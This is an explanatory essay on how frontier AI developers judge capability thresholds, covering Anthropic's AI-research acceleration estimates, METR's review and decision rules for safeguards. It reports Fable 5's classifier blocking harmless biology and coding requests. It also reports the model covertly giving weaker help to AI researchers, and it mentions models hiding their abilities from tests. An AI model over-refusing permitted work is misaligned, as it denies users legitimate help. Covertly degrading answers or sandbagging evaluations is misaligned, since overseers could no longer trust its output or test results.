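In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, which covers the period up to July 15, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

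METR read both the public and private versions and calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because the public wording was true but suggested a comfortable margin, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.

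METR and Anthropic disagreed less about whether the threshold had been crossed. METR thought it plausible that this had happened by July 15, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. They also had to separate AI's contribution from other causes. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but believed AI was a key reason the faster trend had continued.

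Anthropic's measures also gave different results for its newest model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had an internal model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that it did not plan to release. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points out that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suggests that Anthropic may not have given the model the general skills that raise the index. If so, the index could understate progress in the ability that the threshold is about.

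### METR's estimate of the pace

On November 5, METR published a much broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Over eleven weeks, its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, but did not use those models themselves.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. News reports left out some of this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, opened with the claim that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The limit to well-specified tasks matters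 because those tasks have answers that someone can check, while much of research consists of deciding which task to attempt.

The index is most of the METR evidence that readers can see. In the main analysis, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Both ranges include two, so the index could not show whether the rate of progress had doubled.

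The estimate also depends on the choice of models, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the change.

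Including unreleased models raised the estimate. Public models alone could have suggested a single jump with Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces how the published estimates rose over a few weeks, from at least 1.5 in the system card for Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later one and 1.9 with the newest internal models. Each addition made a lasting change more likely, but also showed how much the estimate depends on the last few models, and only people inside the company know how those perform.

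METR then had to judge how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, with other factors playing a larger role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this. One researcher told METR that colleagues now tried many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

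The day after METR's assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her conclusion follows if the test is whether progress is twice as fast as it was before AI helped much. But the policy also requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 times the old one, so AI would have raised it by a factor of only 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7. METR's central estimates fall somewhat short of the threshold on this reading, though they are uncertain enough that the true factor could easily be above two.

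Readers can't settle the question themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its highest-level conclusions and indicate where redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

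The company has a serious reason for redacting the evidence. A detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help competitors do the same, which would worsen the danger behind the threshold. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second outside group might reach a different conclusion.

### Why twelve times and twice can both be true

Anthropic's staff also voted in informal Slack polls by adding emoji reactions. On average, they reported that in October 2026 the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The table lists this estimate with others, which measure several different things.

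| Estimate | What it measures | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 | Staff's own productivity | 2x (median) |
| METR's survey of technical workers | Speed at their tasks | 3x (median) |
| METR's survey of technical workers | Value of their work | 1.4x to 2x (medians) |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | Staff's speed at their own work | 12x (average) |
| METR's main AECI analysis | Pace of model improvement | 1.9x |

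Output can also grow much faster than progress. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. An online comment on an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, describes how a team can test more ideas for less money but find good ones about as often as before.

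Even if every researcher is 12 times as fast, much of a research project doesn't depend on the researcher's speed. Suppose a project takes ten days, with five spent on thinking and programming and five on waiting for a model to train. If AI makes the first part 12 times as fast, the project takes 5/12 + 5 ≈ 5.4 days. That is only about 1.8 times as fast as before, even though the researcher feels 12 times as fast.

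Cotra applies the same idea to the whole company, where progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. In the policy's example, each contributes a factor of three in an ordinary year, for a total of nine, so doubling the pace means a total factor of 9² = 81. If compute still only triples, better algorithms have to contribute 81 / 3 = 27. Since 27 is 3³, algorithms must improve at three times their usual pace for overall progress to double. Cotra herself estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to between two and three because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

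Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labor × experiment compute).

If the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, doubling the pace requires four times as much research labor, and tripling it requires 3² = 9 times as much. Cotra raises this range to about ten times because the easiest discoveries come first and each later one takes more work. This is close to the 12x in the staff polls. She compares the increase to a researcher getting ten days of work done each calendar day, rather than to a team of ten, because teams lose time to coordination.

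The close match is weaker evidence than it seems because the result depends heavily on the assumption that labor and compute matter equally. If labor had a weight of 0.7 and compute 0.3, tripling algorithmic progress would take only 3^(1/0.7) ≈ 5 times as much labor. With the weights reversed, it would take 3^(1/0.3) ≈ 39 times as much. Both sets of weights are plausible, so someone who expected either answer could have chosen weights that supported it.

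The model is more useful for showing how little an error in the polls would change the overall pace. With equal weights and no diminishing returns, a twelvefold gain in labor would speed up algorithmic progress by √12 ≈ 3.5 times and overall progress by (1 + 3.5) / 2 ≈ 2.2 times. If staff had overestimated their gains by a factor of three, the true gain would be fourfold, making algorithmic progress twice as fast and overall progress (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5 times as fast. AI could therefore be speeding up progress considerably even if the polls were far off. But whether the threshold is met depends on the difference between 1.5 and 2.2, and an emoji poll isn't precise enough to tell them apart.

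### The November 10 determination

Anthropic announced in a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred and warned that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said that it had met the threshold, basing this judgment on its forecasts and overall pace rather than its current models.

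One day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. It also thought the model was not close to replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The threshold allows for this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes.

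There is good reason to act on expectations here, because evidence of faster research arrives late. If the pace of research doubled in January, the first model to benefit might be ready in April, and the company would need several more to distinguish a faster trend from one unusually good model. By then it might be autumn, and the faster research would have been going on for most of a year. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators" of this kind.

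But a determination based on forecasts is much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them. Zinner also found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said that it was still assessing the data and what meeting the threshold implied, and that it would publish more.

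Here the forecasts led Anthropic to accept a commitment, so there is less reason to suspect that it skewed them in its own favor. But a company that wanted to avoid the commitment could cite equally private forecasts that progress would slow down. Others could check Anthropic's forecasts if it gave METR a dated prediction of its index scores for the next year, and METR published the prediction once the models were out and the figures no longer helped competitors.

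## The cost of missing a threshold and the cost of a false alarm

If Anthropic's private forecasts turn out to be wrong, it declared its AI research threshold met too early, but waiting for firmer evidence might have meant declaring it too late. A developer misses a threshold when it judges a model to be below a level the model has already crossed, and raises a false alarm when it judges a model to be above a level the model hasn't reached. How sure a developer should be before it acts depends on how bad each error would be.

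### A rule for when to act

Let p be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, C the cost of adding safeguards to a model that did not need them, and L the extra cost of leaving them off a model that did. A developer that acts expects to lose (1 − p) × C. One that does not act expects to lose p × L. Acting is better when p × L > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 1/51, or about 2%. If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%. Acting at a 20% chance, as in the earlier example about Opus 4, makes sense if a miss is four times as bad.

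The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, applied the same rule to someone deciding whether to skate on a lake that may not have frozen hard enough. He pointed out that the rule needs only ratios. A developer therefore doesn't have to put a number on the harm of a pandemic, as long as it can say how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed threshold.

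L is easy to overstate because it depends on the expected harm that safeguards would prevent, not on the damage from the worst case. In the earlier example, Heron added 0.1 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.01 with them. Suppose each attack would do $10 billion of damage, and the safeguards cost $100 million a year, mostly in blocked research. If Heron has crossed the threshold, the safeguards prevent 0.09 × $10 billion = $900 million of expected damage a year. Subtracting their $100 million cost gives an L of $800 million, so the cutoff is 100 / (100 + 800) ≈ 11%. If each attack would do $1 trillion of damage, the cutoff falls to about 0.1%.

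Testing Heron can't show which of those damage figures is right, but the choice between them determines how much testing is enough. In the benchmark example, a carefully obtained low score left a 5% chance that Heron was above CB-1. That is low enough to treat a crossing as ruled out if the cutoff is 11%, but not if it is 2%.

### What a missed threshold costs

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can add safeguards after discovering that it missed a threshold. By then, an attacker may already have the help they needed, and good safeguards take time to build. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a crude biology filter and needed about two months to produce a more precise one. A developer that discovered a missed threshold late would probably have to impose crude safeguards immediately.

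A developer that misses a threshold might never find out. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Those states would have strong reason to hide that a model was useful to them.

Published weights make a miss much worse because the developer can't recall them. Suppose a developer discovers a miss on a hosted model after three months, while published weights would stay useful to attackers for five years. If harm builds up steadily, the miss on published weights does 20 times as much damage. If a miss was 50 times as bad as a false alarm for the hosted model, it is 1,000 times as bad for published weights, and the cutoff drops from about 2% to about 0.1%.

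### What precautions cost

Fable 5 also shows how safeguards can get in users' way. Anthropic believes the model could give an attacker significant help, so this is not an example of a false alarm. But if a developer put the same safeguards on a harmless model, they would hinder its users without making anyone safer.

Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Small automated systems called classifiers checked each request and sent anything suspicious to a weaker model. Anthropic said the alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported complaints within a day or so of the launch that harmless questions were being blocked.

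The genomics researcher Rob Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes asking Fable 5 to plan a rewrite of salmon, his widely used tool for measuring gene activity, in a different programming language. The classifier rejected the request immediately, although earlier Claude models had helped him convert several similar programs. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at a Gates Foundation institute, also reported that the system had switched him to another model, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. (Anthropic's figure was for harmless requests in general, not greetings.)

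An average below 5% hides how often biology questions were blocked, because most sessions don't involve biology. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test from June 2026, found that Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 ordinary exam questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them. Fable 5 blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. It also blocked 11 of 15 virology questions. The write-up emphasizes that this is fewer than in high-school biology, but with so few questions, the difference could easily be chance.

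In Anthropic's own tests, its August update cut biology-related rerouting by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and the company acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Two months earlier, pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* had reported that Anthropic was promoting the model for drug discovery. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers research projects up to $50,000 in credits but limits biologists and chemists to the weaker Opus models while the company sets up an access program with the US government. On its help page, Anthropic calls the safeguards "intentionally broad" and explains that they also check files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

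How much a biologist loses when filters block her work depends on what she would have had otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that without overeager filters there would have been no public Fable 5, so users should compare it with having Opus all the time. That is fair as a defense of the release, but it assumes that the model is dangerous enough to need the filters. In a false alarm, the model doesn't need them, so the right comparison is with an unrestricted Fable 5.

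He also quotes an exercise from Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos 5, the same underlying model. Teams of two spent 16 hours with it on a beneficial biology project, and expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Two of the three teams of generalists beat all three teams of specialists. Anthropic considered this its strongest single sign of CB-2 capability, and it also suggests how much help blocked researchers are missing. A more capable model makes both errors more harmful, so L doesn't necessarily grow faster than C.

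Safeguards can also make the next capability judgment harder. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent testers using Anthropic's own apps could receive answers from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. The programming tool Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log, so a tester who didn't check it could attribute Opus 4.8's score to Fable 5.

A delay affects everyone, not only biologists. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable and Mythos. Patro explains that Anthropic could not verify which users were US citizens, so it withdrew the model until negotiations ended a couple of weeks later. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers* reports that the government said it had found a way around the safeguards. Nobody has shown that this was a false alarm, but it suggests how much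 blunter a halt is than a filter.

Anthropic lost some credibility too. At launch it disclosed in a long technical document that Fable 5 would covertly give less effective help to people developing frontier language models, even though it had not judged the model to be past the AI research threshold. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an angry reaction, it made the safeguard visible within 48 hours and called secrecy "the wrong tradeoff". Mowshowitz thinks hiding the safeguard had a real advantage, because attackers can probe a visible one, but that the suspicion it caused among everyone else outweighed this.

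That suspicion persisted in November. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, reported a developer's accusation that Claude models try to sabotage machine learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades answers about this research when users ask for them, but said it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training. The accusation may well be wrong, but the June episode makes it harder to dismiss.

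A developer that takes precautions when there is a 2% chance that a model has crossed a threshold should say in advance that most of those precautions will prove unnecessary. Otherwise, every uneventful year will look like evidence that it exaggerated the risk.

### How much evidence is enough

Deciding how bad each error would be is a moral judgment as well as a scientific one. This is the basis of the argument from inductive risk, the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasons that no evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner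 wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had insisted on being that their first bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves how sure they needed to be.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that the consequences of error already matter when researchers choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results, before anyone accepts a hypothesis. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists re-examined the study's rat liver slides in 1980 and 1990 and reported different numbers of tumors. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review, which the paper industry requested, could not agree on how to classify some slides and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulation of dioxin as a result.

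When a weapon plan might or might not work, an expert grader who rejects it risks missing a real danger, and one who accepts it risks causing unnecessary regulation. Suppose 20 people without Heron write two clearly workable plans and one doubtful one, while 20 people with Heron write four clearly workable plans and six doubtful ones. A strict grader counts only the clearly workable plans and finds a twofold uplift (4 against 2). A lenient grader also counts the doubtful ones and finds more than a threefold uplift (10 against 3). The 2.8-fold cutoff that Anthropic used for Opus 4 lies between these results.

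Hiding which group each plan came from doesn't solve this. Douglas points out that this blinding cancels a grader's leaning only if doubtful cases are spread evenly between the groups. A model that turns hopeless plans into doubtful ones would spread them very unevenly.

The other sources all involve similar value judgments, because someone has to set a benchmark's pass mark, choose the significance level for an uplift study, or decide how many worried users justify an investigation.

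### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey agreed that the required confidence depends on the stakes, but concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. He thought they should instead report how probable each hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. In his example, a batch of polio vaccine might be meant for children or for pet monkeys. The same probability that it is safe could be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children, so a single verdict of "safe" cannot serve both uses.

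Capability thresholds have the same problem when several decisions depend on them. Suppose evaluators estimate a 10% chance that Heron has crossed CB-1, and the developer has three decisions to make. The cost ratios below are invented.

| Decision | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Cutoff | What to do at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter requests to the hosted model | 50 times | 2% | Filter |
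| Postpone release by six months | 4 times | 20% | Don't postpone |
| Withhold the weights | 1,000 times | 0.1% | Withhold |

A single finding that Heron has or hasn't crossed the threshold would lead to a mistake on at least one of these, so Jeffrey's advice is better than the yes-or-no judgment most policies require.

Rudner had anticipated the reply and objected that a scientist who reports a 10% probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, which is another value-laden decision. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and admitted that these difficulties "may be fatal".

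Douglas's version is a bigger problem for threshold judgments. By the time an evaluator reports 10%, someone has already chosen how hard to try to elicit the model's capabilities and how to grade the doubtful plans, and whoever receives the number can't correct for choices they don't see. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, thinks that Douglas and others have not refuted Jeffrey. MacGillivray (2019) wants value judgments made in a structured analysis of the decision rather than mixed informally into the risk assessment.

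Evaluators can resolve much of the disagreement for a developer by reporting a range and showing how it depends on their choices. If lenient marking gives 15% and strict marking gives 1%, the developer should withhold the weights and need not postpone the release either way, so only the filter remains in dispute. Rudner would probably have approved, since he thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about their value judgments instead of making them "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly".

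The report also has to be detailed enough for the decision. Anthropic's survey of 16 staff about Opus 4.6 had a single box for every probability below 50%. With a cutoff of 2%, a belief of 1% is a reason to do nothing and a belief of 40% is a strong reason to act, so even 16 identical answers in that box would not inform the decision. Those answers could settle the decision only for a company that considered a false alarm at least as bad as a miss. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (Steele, 2012) revives Rudner's argument by looking at the form in which advisers must communicate. In a survey, whoever chooses the answer boxes decides which differences of opinion matter.

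Some people doubt that anyone can sensibly estimate the probability of a threshold crossing. For decisions without usable probabilities, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of adding safeguards is C and the worst outcome of not adding them is L. If L is greater than C, the rule is to add safeguards to every model, whatever the tests show. Jeffrey considered this too pessimistic as a general policy, though he accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right and that he could not explain when. The precautionary decisions of 2025 were close to minimax but did not fully follow it, because Anthropic still used its evidence to release Sonnet 4 without the stronger protections.

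### Which way each source errs

Knowing which mistakes a source usually makes is more useful than knowing only that it makes some. The last column is a rough judgment based on the studies and cases described so far.

| Source | Causes misses when | Causes false alarms when | More likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday users | Nobody tries dangerous tasks, or the model refuses them | People infer one ability from another | Miss, for weapons |
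| Developers' own staff | The survey hides moderate worries | They mistake speed for valuable work | False alarm on acceleration |
| Expert red-teamers | A few people have a few hours | They assume that novices could use the model as well as they do | Unclear |
| Expert forecasters | They expect capabilities to arrive later than they do | They overestimate beginners | Miss on timing, false alarm on uplift |
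| Benchmark suites | The model refuses, or testers elicit it poorly | High scores don't carry over to practical work | False alarm, for novices |
| Uplift studies | Samples are small and models out of date | Written plans stand in for laboratory work | Miss |

Benchmarks used to be more likely to miss a threshold, when models were weak enough that poor elicitation could push their scores below the experts'. In uplift studies, the choice of task matters as much as the sample. Romero-Severson and colleagues found that volunteers without AI could mostly complete the study's procedure with some help, so the study could have missed a real uplift.

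### Combining two sources

Suppose two independent sources each miss 30% of the models that have crossed a threshold and raise a false alarm for 10% of those that haven't. The developer can act when either source indicates a crossing, or only when both do.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Use one source | 30% | 10% |
| Act on either | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% |
| Require both | 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |

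Whether it is better to act on either source or to require both depends on how the cost of a miss compares with the cost of a false alarm, C. Suppose 10% of models have crossed the threshold and a miss costs 50C. Acting on either source misses 9% of the models that have crossed and raises a false alarm for 19% of those that haven't, so the average cost per model is 0.1 × 0.09 × 50C + 0.9 × 0.19C ≈ 0.6C. Requiring both costs about 2.6C. If the two errors are equally costly, requiring both is better, at 0.06C against 0.18C. The two rules have the same average cost when a miss is about four times as costly as a false alarm.

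A second source can also help rule out a crossing. One source that finds nothing lowers the probability from the same 10% to about 3.6%, still above the 2% cutoff. If a second source also finds nothing, the probability falls to about 1.2%, and the developer can reasonably leave the safeguards off.

Gupta and colleagues use their evidence in sequence, treating experts' ratings of the instruction in individual plans as a screening signal and only a statistically confirmed uplift as a finding. This is a careful way to report results, but as a trigger it amounts to requiring both sources, which would miss half of all crossings at the error rates above. A developer could instead add temporary safeguards when the screening result comes in, which would at least provide some protection while it waits for confirmation.

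All of this arithmetic assumes that the sources err independently, which they often don't. A model that hides its abilities would hide them from both benchmarks and red-teamers. If the developer tests a poorly elicited version, every result will be too low. Deloitte was involved in most of the tests of Opus 4, so those tests could also have shared errors.

Suppose that in 20% of crossings, a shared blind spot makes both sources miss. Each still misses 30% of all crossings, so each must miss 12.5% of the rest, which we assume it does independently. The chance that both miss is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125² ≈ 21%, more than twice the 9% for independent sources. Adding more sources with the same blind spot cannot bring it below 20%. If both sources find nothing, the probability of a crossing falls only from 10% to about 2.8%, so a developer with a 2% cutoff would still have to add the safeguards.

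## Which judgment should trigger commitments, and who should make it

Adding more sources does not remove a blind spot that they share. It also does not settle two choices that a policy has to make: which kind of finding triggers a commitment, and who has the authority to make that finding. Each choice needs its own argument, because an outside body could rely on weak tests and a developer could run excellent ones. Critics often treat the two as one issue, for example when they object that a company's tests are weak and that the company graded them itself.

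### Benchmark scores as the trigger

The argument for letting a benchmark score trigger a commitment has three premises:

1. A developer can run the same tests on every model before release.
2. A pass mark set in advance is hard to argue away afterward.
3. A score above the mark is a good enough sign of danger to justify the commitment.

Developers run such tests on every major model, but they don't always complete them. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that, because of technical problems, the company ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications.

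Numerical limits make it harder to argue a result away. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set two in its August 2025 framework. To be deployed, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Anyone with the test questions could check whether xAI had kept to these limits. But the limits apply to how the model behaves with its safeguards on, so a very dangerous model could meet the first one by refusing to answer. The first limit is also weaker against repeated attempts. If a model answers 5% of attempts, independently, someone who tries 14 phrasings of a question has a 1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51% chance of getting an answer.

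In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state the probability and severity of harm they will tolerate, and to use that to set a pair of thresholds, one for the danger and one for the safeguards. They argue that an explicit limit shows when a company weakens its standards.

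That is a good reason to publish numbers, but it doesn't show that a benchmark score is the right number to publish. A company could state that it accepts a one-in-a-million annual chance of a catastrophe and still not know which virology score corresponds to that risk. The study also assessed whether the policies contained certain commitments, not how good those commitments were.

A few test attempts can also decide whether a model reaches a fixed mark. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench and its predecessor scored 87%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, that is a difference of about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI used this test to measure consistency, which it said the predecessor lacked. If the pass mark lay between the two scores, luck could have decided which model reached it. Other evidence did suggest that the new model was more capable, since it completed 12 of 15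 simulated network attacks and its predecessor completed eight.

Whether a high score is a good enough sign of danger depends on what the score triggers. OpenAI considers success on all three of its cybersecurity benchmarks necessary but not sufficient for High capability, partly because the simulated networks lack active defenders. The security company Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a harder test of multi-stage attacks. A high score is therefore a reasonable trigger for a filter that the developer can later remove, but a poor one for a long halt.

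### Uplift as the trigger

People who favor uplift studies start from the wording of the thresholds:

1. A capability threshold describes what people can do with a model.
2. Only an uplift study observes what people can do with it.
3. A commitment should depend on direct evidence of whatever the threshold describes.

The description fits CB-1 and OpenAI's High level for biology, but not every threshold. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity concerns what a model can do without human help, and a change in the pace of progress can meet Anthropic's AI research threshold. Comparing people with and without the model would not directly measure either.

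Even for biological weapons, a developer still has to argue from the study's harmless substitute task to the real thing.

The demand for direct evidence is the weakest part of the argument, because indirect evidence is sometimes enough to justify acting. If Anthropic and OpenAI had waited for a statistically significant laboratory result before adding biological safeguards in 2025, Active Site's trial would not have given them one, and its results would have come nine months late.

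Uplift triggers are more practical when the study is quick, as Amazon's was, but that study measured written plans rather than what people could carry out.

### Expert judgment on a written argument

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy relies on experts to write an analysis of all the evidence and on executives to judge it. The reasoning behind this approach is roughly:

1. Nobody can specify in advance which tests will matter for the next model.
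2. Experts who weigh all the evidence will notice things that a fixed rule would miss.
3. They will weigh it fairly, even when one answer would be very costly for the company.

Anthropic's experience supports the first claim. Its original policy required the board to approve evaluations beforehand and the company to keep a sixfold buffer between its current models and a threshold. According to the policy's change log, Anthropic dropped board approval because its most accurate tests changed too often. It dropped the fixed buffer because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine the right size. Testing every three months had also distracted teams from improving their methods.

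Experts can notice risks that a rule doesn't cover. None of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy covered the cyberattack abilities that led the company to withhold Mythos Preview, so a person had to recognize that those abilities mattered.

A company with a stake in the result may not judge its own models fairly. GovAI explains that Anthropic argued its earlier policy created a perverse incentive not to declare that it had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing one would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Version 3 of the policy weakens this incentive by attaching lighter consequences to most thresholds.

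But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and helped develop the original idea with METR, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal of the consequences was to force developers to work urgently on safeguards. A company that can't proceed without good security has a strong reason to build it. Stronger consequences give a developer more reason to prepare, but also make it harder to trust the developer to admit that a model has reached the trigger. The best solution is to keep the consequences and have someone other than the developer make the judgment.

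In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the new policy's basic principle and complains that the change broke promises that people had relied on for important decisions. Flexibility can bias the outcome even when everyone is honest. Anthropic's one-sided follow-up to its staff survey about Opus 4.6 may have had this effect.

A written argument has an advantage over a private impression because other people can check it for weak steps. METR found several weak steps in Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 4.6. Such review works only if the reviewers can see the evidence and the company has to answer them. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, so two companies could both publish a "strong argument" and mean quite different things by it.

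### User reports as a check after release

User reports usually come too late to be the main trigger, but there is a case for using them as a check:

1. People will use a released model in ways that nobody tested.
2. The developer will learn about the dangerous ones.
3. It will still be able to do something about them.

OpenAI assesses risk partly through post-release monitoring and insights from other deployed models. In July 2026, it reported that limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods had revealed unwanted behavior that its existing evaluations had not caught. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on that behavior, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring.

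The example supports the first claim, but the other two held only because OpenAI was monitoring the model, had limited it to a few users inside the company, and could switch off access. A developer that publishes a model's weights has none of these advantages. Many people who discover a dangerous use will also not want to report it. One lesson is that developers should have a period of monitored internal use before release, when a report can still change the decision to release.

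A credible report should be enough to start a precaution or a new round of testing, but if the harm is rare or easy to hide, neither should end just because there are no reports.

### A two-stage rule

Benchmarks are good at raising an early concern, and uplift studies and expert reviews are better at resolving it. A two-stage rule assigns them these jobs:

1. Before release, the developer runs cheap tests with pass marks set in advance.
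2. If a model reaches the marks, the developer adds provisional safeguards without first deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold.
3. The developer removes those safeguards only if more expensive evidence shows that the model is below the threshold.

OpenAI followed the first two steps with GPT-5.3-Codex. The company calls its pass marks on the three cybersecurity benchmarks "canary thresholds". GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three, so OpenAI applied the High safeguards even though it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition.

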